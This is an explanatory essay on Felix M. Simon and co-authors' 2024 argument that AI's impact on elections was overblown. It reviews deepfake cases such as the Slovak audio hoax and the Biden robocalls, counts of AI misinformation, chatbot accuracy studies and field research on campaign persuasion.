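# Felix M. Simon on AI and the 2024 elections

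## Felix Simon, the predictions for 2024 and the MIT Technology Review article

Felix M. Simon is a communication researcher at the University of Oxford who studies how artificial intelligence changes news and political information. In 2024, when about four billion people were eligible to vote, politicians, technology executives and journalists warned that AI would mislead voters and disrupt elections. Simon thought the warnings were exaggerated. Simon, McBride and Altay (2024) made this argument for general readers in *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown*, published in MIT Technology Review on 3 September 2024, about two months before the US presidential election.

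Simon, a former journalist, has studied AI in newsrooms since 2019. According to the Reuters Institute's *Dr Felix Simon*, his doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute dealt with gatekeeping, or how news organisations select and distribute the news. He then joined the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, where he is now Research Fellow in AI, Information, and News. Much of his work concerns the power of technology companies over the publishers who use their AI. That work won him the Hans Bausch Media Prize from the German broadcaster SWR and the University of Tübingen in May 2023. He also studies misinformation and elections. He is a junior research fellow in politics at Corpus Christi College and, according to his page there, frequently advises media organisations and technology companies on AI.

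His co-authors came from other fields. Keegan McBride studies how new technologies change government and state power. In 2024 he lectured at the Oxford Internet Institute and, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Dr. Keegan McBride*, was also an adjunct fellow at that Washington think tank. By June 2026 he had become a policy director at the Tony Blair Institute, according to Interesting Talks' *Tech Geopolitics* (2026). Sacha Altay is an experimental psychologist at the University of Zurich. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Sacha Altay* describes his main question as why some false beliefs are widespread even though people are mentally equipped to resist misinformation. Of the three authors, he works closest to the question of whether fakes change people's minds.

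### The year of elections

2024 was called the "year of elections" because many elections happened to coincide. India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted, as did the European Union for its parliament. Latkowski and Schiller, in *The First AI Elections*, refer to a record four billion eligible voters, while Simon and his co-authors count at least 73 countries, only 47 of which qualify as full or flawed democracies. In the other 26, the vote was often neither free nor fair, so a fake video could do less damage to it.

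Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, had reached a mass public only a year or so earlier, with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the worry about elections was about deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images made with AI that show a person saying or doing something they did not. A cheap fake misleads without AI, for example by slowing down or cutting a clip, or by putting a false caption under a genuine photograph. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which invited the public to send in suspicious recordings over WhatsApp during the 2024 campaign, used the same distinction to classify them, as it explained on the World Economic Forum's website (2024). The distinction matters for Simon's case because AI adds less to the danger if a cheap fake would have been enough to mislead people.

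Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is the deliberate kind. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay describe microtargeting as analysing people's personal data to work out the interests of a group or an individual, then sending them messages designed to persuade them. Campaigns did this long before ChatGPT. The new fear was that generative AI could write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

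### The warnings and who gave them

In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told CNBC that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting their users from false AI-generated content. Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess'* reported that he said the companies were working on the problem but were also shrinking the teams responsible for it.

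The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published its risk report on 10 January 2024. The more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and industry leaders it had surveyed the previous September ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top short-term danger, according to its *Global Risks 2024* (2024). This finding was only partly about AI, though headlines often treated AI as its subject. In the same ranking, the harmful effects of AI itself came 29th over two years and sixth over ten, as the Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) shows. The Forum treated generative AI as something that magnifies misinformation, and wrote that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies". A survey of this kind measures what well-placed people fear and does not estimate how many votes a deepfake could move.

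Simon and his co-authors open their article with three other warnings, each from a different person. They combine the warnings in one sentence, which links to the sources but doesn't name the speakers. According to these warnings, AI was propelling the world toward a "tech-enabled Armageddon" in which "elections get screwed up", and anybody who was not worried was not paying attention.

The word "Armageddon" comes from Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She used it on 5 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington, where she also said that the world would know by the end of 2024 whether democracy "lives or dies". Her main target was social media. VOA reported that she blamed platforms for competing for attention and so rewarding falsehood, and that she saw generative AI as making an existing crisis worse. Pasquini's *Nobel Laureate Maria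 Ressa Spotlights “Tech-Enabled Armageddon We Are Living Through”* quotes her fuller phrase, which describes the present. Ressa also spoke approvingly of her own news site's use of ChatGPT to draft biographies of political candidates, which its staff then checked.

In a speech at the Atlantic Council in March 2024, Amy Klobuchar, the Democratic senator from Minnesota who then chaired the Senate Rules Committee, asked for legislation. "Let's not stand on the sidelines while our elections get screwed up," she said. The Washington Post quoted the passage the following month, and the Sun Journal (2024) reprinted it.

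Hillary Clinton made the remark about not paying attention at an event on AI and elections that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with Columbia University. The organisers wrote up the event on 2 April 2024. In Aspen Digital's *A.I. Election Threat is Significant* (2024), she then explains that people were at that moment planning to interfere with elections in the United States and elsewhere. Schmidt said at the same event that emotion and powerful videos drive how people vote, and that the tools for making terrible misinformation were already available all over the world.

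In context, the three quotations are less like forecasts than the article's opening suggests. Clinton was talking about intentions, Klobuchar was urging Congress to act, and Ressa was condemning an industry. Clinton and Klobuchar also spoke after the election year had begun, so the article is wrong to count their remarks among the "earliest predictions". A calm run of elections is strong evidence against Schmidt's "mess" but weak evidence against Clinton's claim about intentions, because Simon and his co-authors accept that people were using AI to try to influence votes. Simon and Altay nevertheless used the same three quotations again in their 2025 essay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, and explicitly tied them to generative AI.

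Still, people did make the predictions the article disputed. The New Republic's *Stop Overhyping AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024), a sceptical piece from the same autumn, lists several more of them, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned of a "political earthquake". MIT Technology Review itself had forecast that AI would "without a doubt" turbocharge political misinformation.

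### *Misinformation reloaded?*, October 2023

Simon had taken his position before the election year began, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. It examined the fears that generative AI would produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation fitted to each reader. (Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist in Paris.) On quantity, they answered that false stories were already plentiful and mostly went unread. Most are consumed by a small group of people who look for them, so extra supply changes little unless there is unmet demand. On quality, they pointed out that Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible and that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. By their reckoning, misleading content is so rare compared with reliable content that AI would have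 to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance. On personalisation, they argued that AI makes a message easier to write but no easier to get to the right person.

The figure of 20 to 100 depends on a demanding standard, because misinformation could do damage in a close race long before it outweighed reliable news across a whole country. The three authors acknowledged other limits. Their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they could not rule out a larger harmful effect elsewhere. That was a considerable reservation, since India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh were among the countries voting in 2024. They set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots might befriend many people and then feed them falsehoods. They also gave little space to a fourth worry, that chatbots would misinform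 people by accident, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to become a serious risk to society.

### The article of 3 September 2024

In the MIT Technology Review article, Simon and his co-authors argue that early claims about AI and elections "appear to have been blown out of proportion", and that the trend was unlikely to change in the votes still to come, including the American one. Government Technology carried a syndicated reprint titled *Is the Impact of AI on the Election Being Overblown?* The article first reviews the year so far, using statements from Meta and a count by the Alan Turing Institute. Simon and his co-authors then give four reasons why the predictions went wrong: mass persuasion is hard, AI content has trouble reaching its audience, microtargeting works less well than people feared, and voting depends on many things besides information. They grant that some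 concerns are warranted, such as the harassment of female politicians with AI. They then discuss threats unrelated to technology, including the disenfranchisement of voters and the intimidation of election officials, and explain why politicians find AI a convenient scapegoat. They close with the harms of alarm, chiefly public distrust and neglect of those older threats.

### Simon's other work in the election year

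The article was one of several pieces on elections, AI and the media that Simon published or contributed to in 2024:

- **June:** a Reuters Institute report on how three chatbots answered questions about the European Parliament election in France, Germany, Italy and Spain.
- **Before 4 July:** the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024), a first look at the same problem in Britain.
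- **15 July:** a chapter with Andrea Carson, a political communication scholar at La Trobe University in Australia, in a volume that UK Election Analysis (2024) brought out less than two weeks after the vote. Carson and Simon (2024), in *Facebook’s role in the General Election*, found that Nigel Farage drew about 40 per cent of all Facebook interactions with the major parties and candidates, though they could not exclude that bots had inflated his total. AI does not come up in the chapter.
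- **19 September:** the full study of chatbots and the UK election, with Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen.
- **During the year:** "How we were deepfaked by election deepfakes" in the Financial Times, which his University of Oxford profile lists among his media work, alongside items in the New York Times and Prospect on AI and journalism. The profile also describes him as a monthly columnist for Nikkei.

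The Reuters Institute's September study, *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, addressed the worry that *Misinformation reloaded?* had set aside. Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen collected 100 questions with checkable answers, drawing on fact-checkers, broadcasters and official election guides. Forty-five were about procedure and basic facts about the vote, 48 were about claims that fact-checkers had examined, and seven were about party policy. Between 24 June and 3 July 2024, the researchers put every question to ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot that answers from web searches and links to its sources.

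Gemini declined 90 of the 100 questions, probably because Google had restricted what it could answer about elections. ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity answered nearly all of them. ChatGPT-4o was right 78 per cent of the time and Perplexity 83 per cent, according to figures the Reuters Institute (2024) released with the study, and the remaining answers were partly or wholly wrong. ChatGPT-4o named Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party two months after he had announced his resignation. Perplexity listed several candidates for one Welsh constituency, but only the Labour candidate was standing there.

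Those percentages depend on judgement. The lead author coded all 300 responses after the team discussed a sample, and an answer with a minor error counted as correct if its main point was right. The questions may also differ from those that voters actually asked.

An error in roughly one answer out of five is a poor record for a source of voting information, but few people used chatbots that way in 2024. The authors cite a Pew survey in which 2 per cent of Americans had used ChatGPT for election information. In their own research in Britain, about 40 per cent of people had tried a chatbot, and only 22 per cent of those had used one to get information. They expected this use to rise as companies built generative AI into search engines, phones and messaging services.

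## The deepfakes of the 2023 and 2024 elections, and how many there were

In the September 2024 article, Simon and his co-authors write that efforts to influence elections with AI "have not been fruitful". The Government Technology reprint draws its evidence from Meta and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and describes no individual deepfake. Accounts of specific fakes come from journalists, fact-checkers and other researchers. The word "fruitful" is also vague. Nobody has shown that a fake changed the winner of an election in 2023 or 2024, but some fakes reached a large audience and some harmed the people they imitated.

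### The recording of Michal Šimečka

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a clip of just over two minutes appeared on Telegram. It showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, while two voices discussed buying votes in Roma settlements and rewarding Tódová for her help, in a conversation that never happened. According to the International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe*, Tódová found it so stupid that she laughed, but she said it sounded like her voice.

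In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced the clip to a private Telegram account but could not trace it further. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, forwarded it from there to his own channel, where more than 13,000 people viewed it. That afternoon Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where it drew about 50,000 views. Robert Barca, a fact-checker for the AFP news agency, put the total on Facebook at more than 100,000 views, with another 30,000 on Instagram. The clip also spread by chain email, which nobody could count.

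Denník N called the recording a hoax 53 minutes after Marček's post. The police issued a general warning about manipulated recordings within another hour, and AFP published a full analysis that evening. Facebook labelled Marček's post as false but left it up. Slovak law bans campaigning in the two days before a vote. The ban did not keep Denník N's denial from the public, but officials could say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the parties, as Ondřej Kundra explains in The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023).

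Two days later Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with about 23 per cent of the vote, against 18 per cent for Progressive Slovakia. The Times of London asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes". According to the subtitle of Kundra's article, it was, although Kundra himself writes that there is no way to gauge the effect definitively.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that the deepfake story leaves out most of what decided the election. Much of the suspicion came from Šimečka's apparent lead in the exit polls, but distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation, so Fico's message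 already had a large audience when the recording was made.

The numbers support them. The Slovak Spectator reported that both exit polls predicted a win for Progressive Slovakia, but exit polls ask people how they have already voted, so an error in them cannot show that a recording changed anyone's mind beforehand. Four of the last six opinion polls before the ban had put Smer ahead. Smer won by about 148,000 votes, so to change the winner, the fake would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, more than half the number of views Barca counted. A smaller shift could still have mattered, because Fico's coalition also needed the Slovak National Party, which cleared the 5 per cent threshold for entering parliament by about 19,000 votes. There is no evidence that the recording helped it do so.

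De Nadal and Jančárik also warn against assuming that the fake had no effect. They respond to the point about mainstream news in *Misinformation reloaded?* by arguing that Slovaks trust the news so little that more of them probably look elsewhere. Much of the clip's circulation was on Telegram, where researchers see little. Prominent politicians also shared it, so studies of how often ordinary users come across false websites would miss part of how it reached voters.

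### New Hampshire and London

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The message, as quoted in *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), was that "it's important that you save your vote for the November election", although voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Recipients complained, journalists reported the story the next day, and investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

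Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, discuss the call in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They doubt it had much effect, since it could work only on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. They add that a human impersonator could have made the same recording. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won easily through write-in votes, though the result doesn't show how many people stayed at home.

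The fake audio of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, dates from 2023, though writers often list it among the deepfakes of 2024 and some place it in that year's mayoral campaign. The imitation of Khan called for Armistice Day to be rescheduled to make room for a pro-Palestinian march, according to *Not My Voice!*, a catalogue of harms from AI speech generators published in February 2024. The march took place on Armistice Day, 11 November 2023, about six months before Khan stood for re-election.

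The recording spread on social media, including among far-right groups, before Khan and the police said it was fake. Khan told the BBC in February 2024 that it had almost caused "serious disorder". Far-right crowds clashed with police in central London on the day of the march, but politicians and newspapers had been arguing about the march for weeks, and nobody has separated the recording's effect from that of the wider argument. Khan won in May, but any harm the fake did was to public order and to him, which an election result would not show.

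### India's authorised clones

Political campaigns themselves made many of the AI impersonations in India's 2024 election. Candidates had their own voices cloned to phone voters and greet them by name. Parties used AI to translate speeches into languages the speaker did not know. One party in Tamil Nadu released a message in the voice of Jayalalithaa, its former leader, who had died in 2016. Wired reported an estimate of more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began.

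Others made fakes without permission. In April 2024 Reuters reported on two videos in which the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh appeared to criticise Narendra Modi, the prime minister. The videos drew more than half a million views in about a week. Both actors said the videos were fake and complained to the police. Modi stayed in office, though his party lost its majority, and no study has tied either outcome to AI.

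Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people in India used deepfakes for trolling more than for spreading false information. Their example of an effective falsehood from the same campaign is a cheap fake, in which someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi, saying that Modi would not win. One Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan put the ratio in Bangladesh at more than twenty to one.

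The authorised calls are harder to judge. The candidate has agreed to the message, but a voter who is greeted by name may think the candidate is speaking to her when software produced the greeting.

### What researchers counted

The article cites the Turing Institute as finding signs of AI interference in 19 of "more than 100 national elections held since 2023". That description is slightly wrong, because some of the elections had not yet been held. The institute's researchers looked at 112 elections that had taken place since January 2023 or were still to come in 2024, as Horton (2024) reported in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* when the study came out on 29 May. Interference had less time to appear in the elections still to come, so 19 out of 112 probably understates the rate. The figure also counts elections rather than fakes, so a country with one fake counts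 as much as a country with fifty.

The same researchers found early damage of other kinds. Voters were unsure what was real, deepfakes stirred up hatred of politicians, and some politicians exploited AI disinformation for their own gain. Simon and his co-authors quote only the reassuring part of the study, though they raise harassment and distrust later in their article.

In September 2024 the institute reported 16 viral fakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Its researchers concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected the results, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. They wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* that most of the viral British fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. A Russian-linked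 operation also used chatbots to rewrite news stories, but it left its instructions to the chatbot in many of the articles, which attracted few readers.

Such totals depend heavily on how people search. Researchers working with DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, found 14 AI cases in France alone in 482 news articles from January to mid-July 2024. The numbers also rose after Simon and his co-authors wrote that the trend was unlikely to change. In the American campaign, the Turing researchers found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

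Other researchers measured the share of misinformation that involved AI:

- **Meta's platforms:** under 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated, by the company's own account.
- **WhatsApp in India:** about 1 per cent of 1,858 viral messages, which Kiran Garimella and Simon Chauchard described in Nature in June 2024.
- **The United States:** about 6 per cent of the examples of election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project, an education charity. Cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI content in its collection.

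Simon and his co-authors use two statements from Meta and concede that the company has an obvious interest in a low figure. A Meta report on covert influence operations found that generative AI gave these operations "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said people had made little use of the tools "on a systematic basis" to disrupt elections. Both statements concern organised interference, which excludes most of the people who made the British fakes. The WhatsApp study is a more useful check because outside researchers carried it out and it covered messages that a search of public posts would miss.

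Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections listed by Wired. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive, including satire, wrong answers from chatbots and open uses such as translation. For each of the other 39, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed deepfakes actually featured a hired actor. The Purdue University database of political deepfakes shows a similar pattern, with satire the most common purpose, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

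The cost estimate is good evidence that each of these fakes could have been made without AI. It is weaker evidence that AI is unnecessary for a campaign that wants thousands of versions, or for a teenager who would never hire an actor. Content can also influence voters without deceiving them. In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-generated cartoons to present himself as lovable. He won the presidency, though nobody knows how much the cartoons contributed.

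### What the counts miss

Searches can miss much of a deepfake's spread, as the Slovak recording shows. Kőváry Sólymos's team looked for it with CrowdTangle, a research tool owned by Meta, and found only 20 posts mentioning it. CrowdTangle covered pages, public groups and verified profiles, but the clip had spread mainly through personal accounts. Daniel Milo, who led the Slovak interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, told Kundra that what his staff had caught was "just the tip of the iceberg", because they had no access to closed groups.

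Researchers at New York University ran into the same difficulty in the United States. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes their attempt to build a full archive of AI in political communication. Few political consultants sent them anything. Google and Meta labelled some advertisements as digitally created but did not make the labels searchable, so research assistants had to look through the advertisements by hand. The team ended up with 71 examples. The researchers argue that such data can't support either the alarm about AI or the claim that the alarm was unfounded. Their list of overconfident phrases includes "we were deepfaked by deepfakes", which is very close to the headline of Simon's piece in the Financial Times.

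Even a complete count would measure only how common the fakes were. A thousand AI images that nobody looks at may matter less than one recording released two days before a vote. Fakes may also change how people feel about the other side without changing their vote. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the Purdue database, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility.

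The Turing researchers compared election results with what the polls had led people to expect and found no clear signs of significant changes. That method can detect only large effects. In a poll of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about two and a half points either way for a party with 20 per cent support, and nearly four points for the gap between two such parties. Even one of the Slovak exit polls, which covered almost 17,000 voters, underestimated Smer's share by nearly four points. With errors of that size, the comparison could not detect a fake that moved one voter in a hundred, even though that is enough to decide a close election. It does make a very large effect unlikely, which counts against the most dramatic predictions for 2024.

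### Simon's comments of 18 September 2024

Two weeks after the article appeared, Melissa Heikkilä reported the Turing Institute's European findings in MIT Technology Review, under the title *AI-generated content doesn't seem to have swayed recent European elections*. Simon told her that AI had given people who wanted to mislead voters little advantage over simpler methods. The figures on cheap fakes support his claim. Samuel Woolley, who studies online propaganda, objected that researchers lacked the data to know how much effect AI had had. He had earlier written about propagandists' growing use of WhatsApp and Telegram, where such data is hardest to get.

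Simon also said that politicians who used AI without disclosing it were potentially a greater risk. For example, before Poland's election in October 2023, the main opposition party, Civic Platform, put out a deepfake of the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, The Dial reported. In the 2024 European campaign, the far-right Identity and Democracy group used generative AI in breach of a code of conduct for the election, according to ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024). The Kofi Annan Foundation's *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (2024) calls labels on AI material from politicians and parties a basic standard of transparency. Counting viral fakes is a poor way to measure this risk, because a party's unlabelled image may never go viral or reach a fact-checker.

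The best-documented harm was to women in politics. During the 2024 British campaign, people used AI to make pornographic fakes of female politicians, many of whom said the fakes had distressed them. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that more such cases could make women less willing to stand. He also reported no conclusive sign that AI disinformation had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. Comparing election results with polls would not show whether women had been deterred from standing, because those who decide not to stand appear in neither.

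## Why the article said AI would change few votes, and why it warned against alarm

Counts of deepfakes don't show how a fake affects the people who see it. On that question, Simon and his co-authors rely mostly on older research into political campaigns. In the text that Government Technology reprinted, they write that the people who predicted disaster had ignored decades of research on persuasion and voting. The article is short and describes almost none of that research. Simon and Altay's 2025 essay, *Don't Panic Yet*, covers much more of it, along with some studies published after the article.

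### Persuading large numbers of people is hard

Simon and his co-authors argue that people who learn something new usually adjust their beliefs only a little and seldom act differently. The best evidence comes from field experiments on American campaigns. A campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves a similar group alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 experiments with mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. In the last two months before a general election, such contact shifted votes by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.29 to 0.55 that easily includes zero. Their best guess is that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of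 the data.

Kalla and Broockman also ran nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's homes. The average effect on vote choice was again zero, even though earlier research on turnout had suggested that face-to-face conversations have the largest effects.

They found exceptions. Contact many months before an election often persuaded people, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't use party labels to choose a side. The average effect on ballot measures was about three points.

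They explain the average effect of zero by arguing that, by the last weeks of a campaign, voters have already heard from the news whatever they care to remember about the candidates, so a leaflet repeats what they know. A deepfake of a scandal that never happened would be new to everyone, and if it were released two days before the vote, its effect would have little time to fade. The zero for leaflets and phone calls therefore doesn't show that a convincing deepfake would also have no effect.

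Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on online advertising, which two much larger trials have since examined. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months, Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each, while nearly 290,000 similar voters saw none. Overall turnout was practically the same in both groups. Among voters who leaned towards Biden, turnout was 0.4 points higher in the group shown the advertisements, and among those who leaned towards Trump it was 0.3 points lower.

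Simon and Altay cite this trial as evidence that even heavy exposure has minimal impact. But Aggarwal and colleagues measured only whether people voted, and they say they could not assess which candidate people chose.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues did study vote choice in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced political advertisements with other advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook participants who kept their political advertisements saw about 23 a week. The researchers detected no effect of the removal on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or belief that the election was legitimate.

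However, much of that advertising was not meant to persuade. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and 46 per cent asked for money, while 26 per cent aimed to persuade. The results also do not rule out a return of up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent. At that upper limit, a million dollars would move the margin by 30,000 votes, enough to decide a close state.

### Content has to reach people

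AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, but people have to see a fake before it can influence them. Simon and his co-authors point out that AI content competes for attention with everything else that people, campaigns and news organisations publish every day. They add that some American strategists expect voters to stop paying attention if campaigns overuse AI content.

In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay cite a 2024 review by Budak and colleagues to support their earlier point that false stories mostly reach a small group who look for them, but they give no figures on reach. They also argue that audiences judge a video by who shares it, so a poor-quality phone clip from the BBC will have more effect than a polished one from an ordinary user. In their view, AI can hardly make that user more trustworthy.

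This last step is doubtful, because impersonation borrows someone else's credibility. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire also went straight to voters' phones, where they did not have to compete for attention in a feed. In Slovakia, well-known politicians shared the fake with their followers.

Buying an audience is not very expensive either. Allcott and colleagues put the average price of presidential advertisements at about $25 per thousand views, so showing an advertisement once to 200,000 people would cost about $5,000. The argument about reach is therefore a strong response to the fear of a flood of anonymous AI content, but a weaker response to the fear of a single fake that a politician shares or a campaign pays to distribute.

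### Tailored messages add little

Microtargeting was feared well before 2024, largely because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. Simon and his co-authors respond that voters recognise and dislike excessively tailored messages, and that campaign professionals use AI mainly for routine work such as fundraising.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) was one of the most direct tests available when the article appeared. Hackenburg and Margetts built a web application that collected participants' personal and political details and passed them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 used them to write a message of about 200 words on one of four policy issues. Of the 8,587 participants, some received a message that fitted their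 characteristics, some received one written for the wrong characteristics, and others received an untargeted message or were in a control group.

| Message | Average shift in opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Untargeted | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong characteristics | 3.12 |

The gap between the tailored and untargeted messages was small enough to be due to chance. But on sanctions against China, the tailored message was clearly weaker, producing a shift of 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the untargeted one. Messages tailored to nine characteristics did no better than messages tailored to one.

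The experiment supports the article's claim about microtargeting but not its claim about persuasion in general, since a short generic text moved opinion by six points. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the influence of such models may come from their untargeted messages. The setting explains part of the difference from Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero. Participants answered straight after reading, heard no reply from an opposing campaign, and were asked about policies, on which people are easier to persuade than on their choice of candidate.

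Other researchers disagreed about tailoring. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies of AI-written advertisements matched to people's personalities and warned of a "manipulation machine" that could work at scale. Simon and Altay object that this research asked people how persuasive they found a message. People give higher ratings to messages they already agree with, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

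Hackenburg and Margetts were also more cautious about their result than the article was about microtargeting. They had tested one model with one method of prompting, and they described their finding as a possible lower bound. When critics warned against treating it as conclusive, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected other experiments to find advantages for personalised messages.

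The article also states that larger AI systems do not automatically persuade better. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested this on almost 26,000 people, using 720 messages from 24 models of very different sizes. Under a logarithmic law, each tenfold increase in a model's size adds about the same amount of persuasive power, so the returns diminish quickly. The finding applies to static messages, whereas a chatbot can answer a voter's objections.

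Choosing whom to contact may matter more than choosing what to say. In *What Campaigns Need to Know*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which groups of voters were open to persuasion. In one state, targeting based on these experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments. If AI made them cheaper, it could help campaigns persuade people even if tailored wording never worked.

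Campaigns' modest use of AI in 2024 is also a weak guide to later elections. Simon and Altay cite a report by Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, which found that most teams used AI for tasks such as drafting emails and posts. This was partly because many staff did not know how to do more with it, which can change by the next campaign.

### Identity and circumstances decide most votes

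Simon and his co-authors list gender, age, class, values, identities and socialisation among the things that shape a vote. They argue that information often plays a secondary role because people tend to accept what fits their existing views. *Don't Panic Yet* gives the example of false statements by Donald Trump. Repeated exposure made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

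Simon and Altay also consider long-term couples, who hear each other's opinions for years. Couples tend to agree about politics mainly because people choose partners with similar views, and there is little evidence that one partner persuades the other. Simon and Altay ask why an AI companion should be more persuasive.

This argument explains well how most people vote, but it is less useful for predicting who wins. If 95 voters in 100 will stay with their party, the other five decide a close election. Loyal supporters also may not vote, and someone can use a fake to try to keep them at home. The argument is weaker still in countries where parties are new or voters often switch, because Kalla and Broockman attribute their results partly to the strength of party labels in American general elections.

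### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows how these limits combine. The percentages are assumptions, and the electorate has 1,000,000 voters:

- 20 per cent of them see a fake, which is 200,000 people.
- 10 per cent of those people are undecided, which is 20,000.
- 2 per cent of the undecided switch sides because of the fake, which is 400.

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the 400 switches move the margin by 800 votes, or 0.08 percentage points.

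These assumptions lean toward overstating the fake's effect. One is that the fake changes the vote of one viewer in 500, while Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact is one in 800. Another is that undecided voters are as likely as anyone else to see it, but Allcott and colleagues found that undecided people saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds.

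In a very close race, even this small shift can change the winner. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. A shift of 0.08 percentage points there would have amounted to nearly 4,800 votes.

Other assumptions give larger shifts:

| Assumption | Voters who change what they do | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of undecided viewers switch sides | 400 | 0.08 points |
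| 2 per cent of one candidate's supporters who see the fake stay at home | 2,000 | 0.2 points |
| 20 per cent of undecided viewers switch sides | 4,000 | 0.8 points |

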